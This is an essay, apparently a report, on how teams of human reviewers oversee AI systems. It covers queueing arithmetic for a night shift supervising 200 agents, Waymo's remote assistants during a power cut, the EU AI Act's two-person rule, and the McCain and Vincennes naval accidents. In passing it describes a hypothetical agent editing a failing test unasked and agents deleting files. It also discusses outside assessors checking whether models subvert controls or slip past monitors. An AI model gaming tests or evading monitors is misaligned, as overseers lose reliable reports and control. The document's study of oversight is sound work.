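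The first checker's reliability also affects how carefully the second one checks. In a study of document checking that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In a simulated inspection of copper parts, the experimenters told some second inspectors that their colleague was very experienced. The colleague actually found only 66% of the flaws, and those inspectors searched as well as the others. People seem to adjust to what they see of a colleague's work. This means that the second reviewer is most likely to relax behind the best first reviewer, and will be least prepared when that person is distracted.

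Expecting scrutiny seems to have the opposite effect. In Cymek's second experiment, the first inspectors believed that a colleague would see their marks, and they spent more time than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of significance. This fits the finding about individual feedback, in which pairs lost their advantage when two people watched the same automation at once and nobody would learn how either had done. Pairs kept their advantage when each person's work was separate, whereas crews in the flight simulation shared one set of buttons.

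Studies of real mammograms are less encouraging than laboratory studies. Cymek cites some that found a small increase in detected cancers when two radiologists read the same images, one that found no difference, and one in which false alarms outweighed the gain. Another study found that blinded second readings detected marginally more cancers than nonblinded ones but also produced slightly more false alarms.

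On the night shift, the company could hide the first reviewer's verdict on repairs to payment software until the second reviewer has recorded their own, and later tell both which faults they missed. This would take longer than letting the second reviewer glance at an approval, so with 200 agents, the company would have time to do it only for the riskiest changes.

### Fixed sets and common queues

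Teams usually divide attention by assigning different agents to different people. The night shift gives each reviewer a fixed set of 25. The eight reviewers could instead share one queue of requests, each taking the next one when free.

Suppose each of 200 agents requests a human decision three times an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. Every hour, the 600 requests create five hours of work, enough to keep five people constantly busy, so eight reviewers can cope. If one event triples the requests, the work would fill the time of fifteen people, more than the eight reviewers on shift could handle.

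| Requests | Each reviewer has 25 agents | Eight reviewers share one queue |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Each is busy 37.5 minutes an hour; average wait about 50 seconds | Equally busy; average wait under 2 seconds |
| Tripled for payments only | The payments reviewer falls behind by 105 requests an hour while seven colleagues have time to spare | Each is busy about 47 minutes an hour; no lasting backlog |
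| Tripled for all agents | The backlog grows by 840 requests an hour | The backlog grows by 840 requests an hour |

The waiting times come from standard queueing formulas, which assume that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary around an average of 30 seconds. A shared queue is faster because no request waits for one busy reviewer while another is free.

It can't make up for a shortage of people, though. If requests triple for all agents for half an hour, 420 will be waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait about 26 minutes. After requests return to normal, the eight reviewers will need to work another 70 minutes without a break to clear the backlog. The lead would do better to pause some agents early.

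Besides answering requests quickly, reviewers must notice problems in agents that haven't asked for anything. Agent 112, for instance, did not request permission to change the test. In an ordinary hour, a reviewer with a fixed set of agents has 22.5 minutes left after answering requests, or only 54 seconds per agent, and this is the only time in which she might notice such problems. With a common queue, someone must still be assigned to check agents that make no requests, or each reviewer may assume a colleague is doing it. The reviewer who answers a request from the queue may also never have seen that agent before, and wouldn't know, for example, that it is using old test data.

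Eight people sharing a queue may be slow to see a pattern. If a database fault causes 60 agents to ask the same question, each reviewer gets seven or eight of those requests, mixed with others. A reviewer whose own 25 agents all ask at once would probably suspect a common cause sooner. The company could combine the two arrangements by giving each reviewer a fixed set of agents, sending overflow requests to whoever is free, and showing the lead how many requests of each kind are waiting.

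The effect of a slow response depends largely on what the machine does while it waits. In early 2026, makers of self-driving vehicles answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A slow response at Aurora should therefore delay the truck without endangering anyone.

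### Waymo's queue during a power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and handles their requests for remote assistance through a shared queue. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but no assistant watches a particular set of vehicles. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says that a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request, a suitably certified assistant gives advice, and the assistant then returns to a "work assignment pool". The car's software can reject the advice. The assistants' job is narrower than joint supervision, but it is a well-documented case of people sharing requests from a large fleet of AI systems.

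On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent an assistant a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

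According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at intersections, adding to the traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by heavy traffic and ordinary delays as well as dark signals. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a local transport agency's account of a hearing in March 2026, gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is apparently the number of stops rather than vehicles. It also reports that people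 had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

The surge also affected Waymo's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold.

In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said that it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. The record at least partly supports him. Nothing suggests that the assistants were inattentive. They had too many requests because one event caused many cars to request help at the same time. Staffing for the average number of requests works when cars need help independently of each other, but during the power cut they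 didn't. Waymo's design choices also contributed, since fewer cars would have needed a response if they had had information about the outage.

The order in which assistants handled the requests may also have mattered. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each request separately, because an assistant who sees only one car at one intersection can't tell which car is holding up the rest.

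Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which helps the team notice that many small requests have one cause. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The public record doesn't include how many assistants were on duty that evening or how long each request waited, so outsiders can't calculate how many more assistants the company would have needed.

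### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require human redundancy for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. An organisation using one may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. It also has an exception for some of the technology's most important uses, in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate.

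The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new date for this category is 2 December 2027.

Since both people must confirm a match, either of them can stop a mistake. If each independently rejects 70% of false matches, 9% get past both. But they will also reject some correct matches. If each independently confirms 90% of the correct ones, 81% pass both checks.

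The two verifiers are unlikely to be fully independent, because they look at the same images, know that the system has proposed a match, and may even use the same AI tool to compare the faces. The closest experiment is probably Skitka's, in which participants obeyed more than half of the wrong prompts and crews did no better than individuals. But her co-pilots did not have to give a separate verdict, which the Act requires of the second verifier. Cymek's experiments support separate verdicts, but her scripted first inspector never marked anything wrongly. We therefore don't know how often a second inspector would have overruled a colleague's false mark, which is the case that matters most here.

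The word "separately" suggests two individual judgments, but the Article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. An explanatory recital in the Act adds that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. The log might then show no difference between two careful comparisons and two quick clicks, the second made after seeing the first. An organisation that wanted the full benefit of two verifiers would hide the first answer from the second verifier and check how well each performs. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans because real ones are so rare. The organisation could similarly mix known false matches into the verifiers' work and tell each of them how many they had caught.

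## Who watches, who decides and who can stop the system

When two reviewers check the same repair, the company still has to decide which of them may approve it and who stops the agent if they disagree. Supervising an AI system involves four duties: noticing an event, interpreting it, authorising a response and, if necessary, stopping the system.

Job titles often don't make clear who has which of these duties. The payments reviewer on the night shift has all four when a problem affects only her own 25 agents. If she notices the same fault in the search software, somebody else has to stop it. A manager asleep at home may have the authority to order a halt but no means of carrying it out. People's actual roles can also come to differ from their titles, as happened when leadership shifted informally aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988.

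### Unclear roles and job performance

Role ambiguity is uncertainty about who is expected to do what, and with what authority. QIC-WD's research summary *Role Stress* distinguishes it from role conflict, in which people have contradictory information about their role rather than too little. A reviewer's role is ambiguous if nobody has told her whether she may reject database changes. She has a role conflict if the lead tells her to reject all of them and a manager tells her to let the urgent ones through.

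Researchers have studied how unclear roles affect performance mostly by asking employees how clear their jobs are and comparing the answers with ratings of their work. The results varied so much that *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) pooled them statistically. *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance* (Abramis, 1994) did so again and found that people with less clear roles performed worse, but the relation was very weak. *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited* (Tubre and Collins, 2000) used more data and estimated a correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and performance, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. For role conflict, the correlation was only −0.07. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples with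 35,265 employees and found that role ambiguity was among the most harmful of seven stressors.

A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 57% of people whose roles are clearer than the median perform above the median, compared with 43% of those whose roles are less clear. Some of this modest difference may arise because managers explain less to employees who are doing badly. When employees rate both their roles and their own work, a bad mood can also lower both ratings.

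The surveys are also a poor guide to joint supervision. They measure how clear each person's job feels during normal work, but a gap between two supervisors' duties may matter for only a few minutes a year. People who are sure of their roles can also be wrong about who has control.

### Three minutes aboard the John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain entered the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Its captain and his second-in-command were on the bridge with the watch team. Less than four minutes later, the ship had turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

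The helmsman had been both steering and working the throttles. At about 05:19 the captain saw him struggling and ordered the watch to divide the work, with the helmsman keeping the steering and the sailor at the lee helm, the station beside him, taking over the engines. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) reconstructs what happened next.

At 05:20:39 steering moved to the lee helm, and control of the port propeller shaft followed eight seconds later. Control of the starboard shaft did not move until 05:22:04. For more than a minute, the man who was supposed to be steering controlled only the starboard propeller, while the man who was supposed to control the engines had the rudder and the port propeller.

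The transfer centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right against a current, so the ship began to turn left. He found that he couldn't steer and reported it within about 20 seconds.

| Person | What they believed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | Only the engine controls were moving; then, that the steering had failed | The steering had moved too |
| Helmsman | The steering had failed | It worked, but from the station beside him |
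| Lee helmsman | He was taking over the engines | He also had the steering, and at first only one of the two shafts |
| Sailors sent to the emergency steering station | They had to take over from a system that had failed | The system worked, and their own console was set to turn the ship left |

At 05:22:05 the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman didn't realise that the two throttles were no longer linked, and he slowed only the port shaft. The starboard propeller kept its old speed, which sharpened the turn to the left. The second-in-command noticed that the ship wasn't slowing enough, but the lee helmsman didn't match the throttles until 05:23:24.

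Meanwhile the bridge had called sailors to After Steering, the emergency steering station. They took control of the steering at 05:23:01, the helm took it back 15 seconds later, and After Steering took it again 11 seconds after that, in what the Navy counted as the fifth transfer. The sailor there took control without first checking the rudder setting on his console, which was 33 degrees left. The tanker struck at 05:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after steering control was first transferred.

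Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau explains in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) how steering control could move without the helmsman's knowledge. The captain had ordered a mode called backup manual 45 minutes earlier, and in that mode any station could take the steering without the helm's agreement. An emergency override button on the console would have restored control, according to findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reprinted in the magazine PassageMaker. If the crew had pressed it when the helmsman reported the problem, they would probably have avoided the collision.

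The crew noticed the problem almost at once and had the means to fix it, but they misinterpreted it. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had really failed, and the crew then carried out the procedure for a breakdown that hadn't occurred. The other duties were also unclear. The ship had no complete list of who should go to After Steering, and the first sailor took nearly a minute to get there. The captain began giving manoeuvring orders himself without the announcement that Navy procedure required, so the officer who normally gave them could not be sure whether he still had that job.

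At 05:20, the helmsman and the lee helmsman were both wrong about which controls they had. A survey of role ambiguity might still have found few problems, because the helmsman knew that his job was to steer and the lee helmsman knew that his was to run the engines.

### What the investigators blamed

The Navy called a captain's responsibility for his ship "absolute" and attributed many of the decisions behind the collision to this captain's poor judgment. His navigator, operations officer and second-in-command had all recommended bringing in a larger, more specialised team before the ship entered the strait, but he decided to wait. The Navy also concluded that no single person was fully responsible. Several of the sailors who handled the steering were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system, and the senior officer responsible for training standards didn't understand the transfer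 procedure either.

In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB placed the probable cause further up the hierarchy, in the Navy's own lack of effective oversight, which had left the ship with poor training and poor procedures. The bridge team's loss of situation awareness was a contributing factor. According to the findings in PassageMaker, the touch-screen controls also made the crew's errors more likely, the written instructions didn't describe how to transfer control, and the watch, especially the lee helmsman, was acutely fatigued. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system stay out of backup manual mode except in emergencies.

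These accounts agree on most of the facts but differ in how far back they place the cause. The NTSB's choice seems more useful for preventing another collision, because replacing the captain would have left every ship with the same controls and the same missing instructions.

### When anyone could act

Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. It differs from the tendency to put less effort into checking when working in pairs, because a person may see the problem clearly and still leave it to someone else.

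In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One speaker, actually a recording, seemed to be having a seizure. 85% of the students who believed nobody else could hear it went for help before the voice was cut off. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person could hear, and to 31% among those who believed four others could.

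The extra listeners were imaginary, but we can calculate how much real ones would have helped. If two listeners each have a 62% chance of acting, independently of each other, the chance that at least one acts is 86%. For five listeners at 31% each, it is 84%. The victim would have been about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one.

Reviewers on a night shift differ from these students because they have assigned jobs and can ask one another questions. The McCain's officers also had assigned jobs and could ask questions, yet the Navy faulted them for not questioning the helmsman's report or following it up. Each may have assumed that somebody else was doing so, but they may equally have believed the report. The direct evidence from AI oversight is also slight, and here it is mainly the hiring exercise in which Gaube and colleagues anticipated the problem on paper.

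### Blame without control

Responsibility can also fall on one person who had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology instead, because the nearest human operator takes the blame when the whole system fails.

One of her cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A preliminary investigation later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. People are poor at taking over from automation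 they have been monitoring, so Uber had given the driver a job that few could do reliably.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. Technicians operating the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Her argument rests on a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so it shows how blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens. The Uber case also fits the metaphor less clearly, since there were concerns that the driver had been looking at a phone.

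One reply is that a named person must still be responsible. If an accident has twenty causes and each person involved can point to the other nineteen, nobody has to change anything. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands". She also used the Therac-25 as an example, because so many programmers and executives had a part in the machine that it was hard to hold any of them to account. Assigning people by name matters before an accident too. The first sailor might have reached After Steering sooner if the McCain had had a complete list of who was to go.

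The two positions are compatible if the company assigns duties in advance and gives each person what the duty requires. It would be fair to hold the payments reviewer responsible for a bad refund change if she had time to read it and permission to reject it, but not if she had 54 seconds to check the agent that made it and her summary left out the edit. In the second case, the responsibility belongs to whoever set the number of agents and approved the summary, and the company should record those names too.

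### A duty table for the night shift

The company can look for unclear duties by writing down what might happen and who would do what.

| Event | Notices | Interprets | Authorises | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent edits a failing test | Reviewer for that part | Same reviewer | Same reviewer | Same reviewer |
| A change to refunds also affects customer accounts | Payments and accounts reviewers | Payments and accounts reviewers | Payments or accounts reviewer | Payments or accounts reviewer |
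| Agents in several parts fail in the same way | Lead | Lead | Lead | Lead |
| Agents in several parts start deleting files while the lead is on a break | Reviewers for those parts | Reviewers for those parts | Manager on call, by telephone | Nobody |

The gap is in the last row. The manager can order a halt of all 200 agents, but the only person with the control to halt them is away from the desk. The reviewers could stop the system part by part by pausing their own agents, if each realised that the problem was general.

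To fix this, the lead names a deputy before each break and hands over the halt control, along with the authority to use it without phoning first. The lead leaves only after the deputy confirms in the log that he has the control, and every screen shows who holds it. These steps are meant to prevent what happened on the McCain, where control moved without the person who lost it knowing. Someone also has to cover the deputy's 25 agents, or he won't have time for the new duty.

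The company could go further and let any reviewer halt all the agents. That would help if the deputy were slow, but it could also lead each reviewer to wait for another. So one person must be responsible for stopping the agents, even though any reviewer could do it. Restarting them would need the lead's approval. This arrangement suits software better than ships, because most halted agents just finish late, whereas a destroyer at 20 knots can't stop immediately. But an agent halted halfway through a database repair could leave the data worse than before.

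The double assignment is in the second row, under "Authorises". Having two people notice a problem, or letting either of them stop it, does no harm. But if either can approve the change, each may rely on the other to review it, and the check is weak even if both do. If each independently rejects 70% of harmful changes, and one approval is enough even if the other reviewer refuses, 51% get through, compared with 30% for one reviewer alone. Requiring both to approve, as with the two people who verify a face match, lets only 9% through.

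The fix is to have the payments reviewer approve changes to refunds, but only after the accounts reviewer has recorded that the change is safe for accounts. Either reviewer's rejection is final unless the lead reopens the case. This slows approval, and an overly cautious reviewer will sometimes block a good change.

Writing a duty down doesn't ensure that people perform it. Two months before the McCain's accident, another destroyer, USS Fitzgerald, collided with a container ship off Japan. The Fitzgerald captain's standing orders required the watch to tell him about ships that came within three nautical miles. The timeline in the Navy's collision reports lists five occasions in the last 100 minutes before the collision when the watch should have told him and didn't. The night shift would need to rehearse its table, for example by having the lead leave the room unannounced to see who halts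 the agents.

### Duties that the EU AI Act gives to deployers

The four duties may also fall to different organisations. The EU's AI Act calls a company that builds an AI system its provider and an organisation that uses one its deployer. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

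Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Together, the two articles cover all four duties and partly address Elish's concern. The legal obligations fall on the provider and the deployer, so a deployer can't meet them just by putting somebody's name on a form.

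The Act is less specific about teams. Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to record which of its overseers decides on a suspension, so a company could appoint three competent people and still have the gap in the night shift's table. Article 26's duties, like the two-person rule, don't apply yet, so there is no record of how deployers carry them out. They probably won't cover agents that maintain ordinary company software even when they do apply.

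### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers let outsiders into their offices to examine how they assess and control their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions.

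METR had worked with much less until then. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

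OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Each assessor works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, in line with principles it had published in September. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that those principles included time to fix problems before publication.

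Several researchers told NPR that this fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo Research had argued in September that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). In November it accepted narrower access but secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, which at least lets readers judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

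The assessors take on two of the four duties, noticing and interpreting, while the companies still authorise and stop. Suppose an assessor finds that a monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage. She can tell the company at once and the public later, but a company employee has to decide whether to pause the model, and the company's duty table should name that employee before the assessor arrives. The agreed scopes need the same scrutiny, because no assessor has the job of finding a fault that lies outside all of them, and the company's staff may be less likely to look for it when assessors are present.

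## How the crew of USS Vincennes misread a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai. The captain's advisers mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several crew members thought it was descending towards them, although the ship's radar measured the climb correctly throughout.

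Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, and his findings were published in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had tapes from the ship's combat system, which recorded each aircraft's position, speed and height and most of the buttons that operators pressed. The tapes didn't cover the consoles of the captain and his two senior officers, and Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, notes that nobody recorded the internal voice circuits. Most of what we know about what the crew told one another therefore comes from memory, although the airliner's movements are known to the second.

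### The room and the people in it

In the ship's combat information center, console operators tracked ships and aircraft and reported what they found to senior officers, who advised the captain. The Vincennes used Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis gives each contact a track number, and an operator who selects a contact sees its course, speed and altitude on a small readout at his console. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his endorsement of the findings that Aegis doesn't identify types of aircraft, which was the crew's job.

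| Station | Work on 3 July |
|---|---|
| Captain, Will Rogers III | Decided whether to fire; mainly watched a fight with Iranian gunboats |
| Tactical action officer | Ran that fight |
| Air adviser, call sign "Golf Whiskey" | Sat beside the captain, judged threats from the air and reported to headquarters by radio |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Worked the controls that assign missiles to a target |
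| Tactical information coordinator | Passed track information around the room and to other ships |
| Identification supervisor | Questioned aircraft electronically and labelled them |

The ship questions an aircraft by sending a signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 replied with Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit.

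The crew was already fighting gunboats when Flight 655 took off. The boats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and the Vincennes had pursued them and opened fire four minutes before the airliner's takeoff. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, adds that the ship had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. At 10:20 one of its guns jammed. To aim the other, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the ship was leaning at 32 degrees as the airliner approached, and people had trouble standing.

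### From take-off to the missiles

The table compares the tapes with what people said at the time or recalled afterwards. It uses Iranian local time and nautical miles.

| Time | On the tapes | What the crew said or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away at 900 feet; Mode III 6760 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy"; several people think they hear the signals intelligence room report F-14s |
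| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; still only Mode III | The identification supervisor sees a Mode II code and announces a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air adviser reports an F-14 to headquarters; one officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Two console operators recall a descent |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | An air controller recalls 7,700 feet |
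| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots |

The crew first labeled the airliner "unknown assumed enemy" because US ships in the Gulf had to treat every aircraft coming out of Iran that way. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but it listed the flight at 09:50, and the plane left at 10:17. Cox thinks the dark room and a difference in time zones also contributed to the crew missing the listing.

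At 10:20 the supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 to all stations. The tactical information coordinator questioned the aircraft again and got only Mode III, which raised no doubt because Iranian military aircraft used Mode III as well. He then reported an F-14 to other ships. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens, and the air adviser told headquarters in Bahrain that one was inbound. All three left out the word "possible", and headquarters had no data of its own to check the claim.

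A minute later, one officer noticed the altitude rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Captain Rogers and the air adviser "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard, but this didn't give anyone the job of checking whether the officer was right.

Rogers had told headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. At 20 miles he held off because the ship had picked up no radar signals from an F-14. The investigators concluded that the ranges and altitudes he heard on the main circuit were correct until about 10:23:45. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting a descent. He spoke in every gap on the circuit, shouting by the end, because he feared the gunboats were distracting the senior officers. The air adviser passed the reports on, and Rogers turned the firing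 key at 10:24:05. The ship launched two missiles 17 seconds later, and they hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report of it may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the matter, because so much else was uncertain and so little time was left. Even at its true height of about 13,000 feet, he added, the aircraft was low enough to attack the ship. He also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because the crew would have assumed the aircraft was an enemy without it. It is also uncertain whether the reports of a descent came before the decision to fire. The coordinator testified that he made them at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine, but the airliner was already 11 or 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key.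 The investigators nevertheless put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Crowe may have underrated the false descent, since Rogers had held fire at 20 miles, which suggests that Rogers was open to persuasion.

### Why nothing cleared the aircraft

Once the crew suspected an attack, they discounted most signs that the flight was innocent. The aircraft was inside a commercial air corridor and sent a civilian code, but an attacker might do the same to hide. It gave off no fighter's radar signals, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The crew also had standing guidance that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft behaving normally.

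The crew also took the aircraft's failure to answer the ship's warnings as a sign that it was hostile. Some warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners were not expected to answer, including one addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Others, on the civilian distress frequency, called an "unknown aircraft" and gave its course and speed. The investigators judged that these didn't make clear which aircraft the ship meant. They also thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. The crew could infer very little from his silence, since an airliner would have been as silent as a hostile fighter.

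Altitude was more informative, and the investigators called it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. The readout in front of the air adviser showed the correct altitude.

### The best officer moves seats

Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had reorganised the watch. Under the ship's original plan, the anti-air warfare coordinator ran its air defence. Rogers put his best air-warfare officer in the seat beside him as air adviser, so that the tactical action officer could concentrate on surface threats. The crew practised the arrangement, and Crist considered it a sound tactical decision.

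The anti-air warfare coordinator was an inexperienced officer, qualified only through on-the-job training. The Department of Defense found that he had become largely a console operator. In the last minute he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons when the system prompted him to select a weapon, and he pressed the right one three seconds after the captain had turned the firing key. By then another operator had asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles.

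The air adviser had to judge the threat and report to headquarters on both the aircraft and the gunboats. He relied on the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor, both junior to him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Crist criticised him for not glancing at the readout, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

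The investigators believed that the tactical information coordinator had stepped in because he saw the anti-air warfare coordinator as weak. Nobody had appointed him to do this, but everyone accepted his reports. Under the old arrangement, an experienced officer would have stood between him and the captain's adviser and might have checked what he said. Rogers's change had strengthened the advice he received directly, but it had unintentionally removed that check.

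The voice circuit made it harder to tell who knew what. It was meant for a few coordinators, but other stations had joined it, and operators didn't always follow the procedure for calling one another. Several people thought the first F-14 report had come from the signals intelligence room, but the man on duty there denied making it.

### Two faults in the displays

The captain and his senior officers looked at four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed each contact's position, course and speed, and an operator could add a label of up to 24 characters, but they could not show changes in altitude. The whole command group could therefore see the label "F-14", but they had to look down at a small readout to find out whether the aircraft was climbing.

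The other fault concerned the box that displayed transponder replies. To question an aircraft, the identification supervisor set a gate, a small area from which the box would accept replies. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning let signals travel unusually far. The investigators concluded that the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, and that the supervisor attached it to the airliner by mistake.

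Aegis never linked a Mode II reply to Flight 655. It matched replies to tracks before storing them, which the separate box did not always do. An operator who compared the two systems would have found a conflict, but he would have needed to know that the gate did not move with the aircraft and to suspect that this mattered.

Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the screens to mark contacts as climbing or descending. Display researchers later studied the problem.

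### Scenario fulfillment

The stationary gate explains the F-14 label reasonably well, but not the descent. Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists how people could report a descent when their consoles showed a climb. He drew on their answer that stress and fixation on the task may have distorted what the crew perceived. The report calls this scenario fulfillment, which means unconsciously bending incoming data to fit a situation one already expects. On this account, the tactical information coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, so he perceived the descent that an attack would involve.

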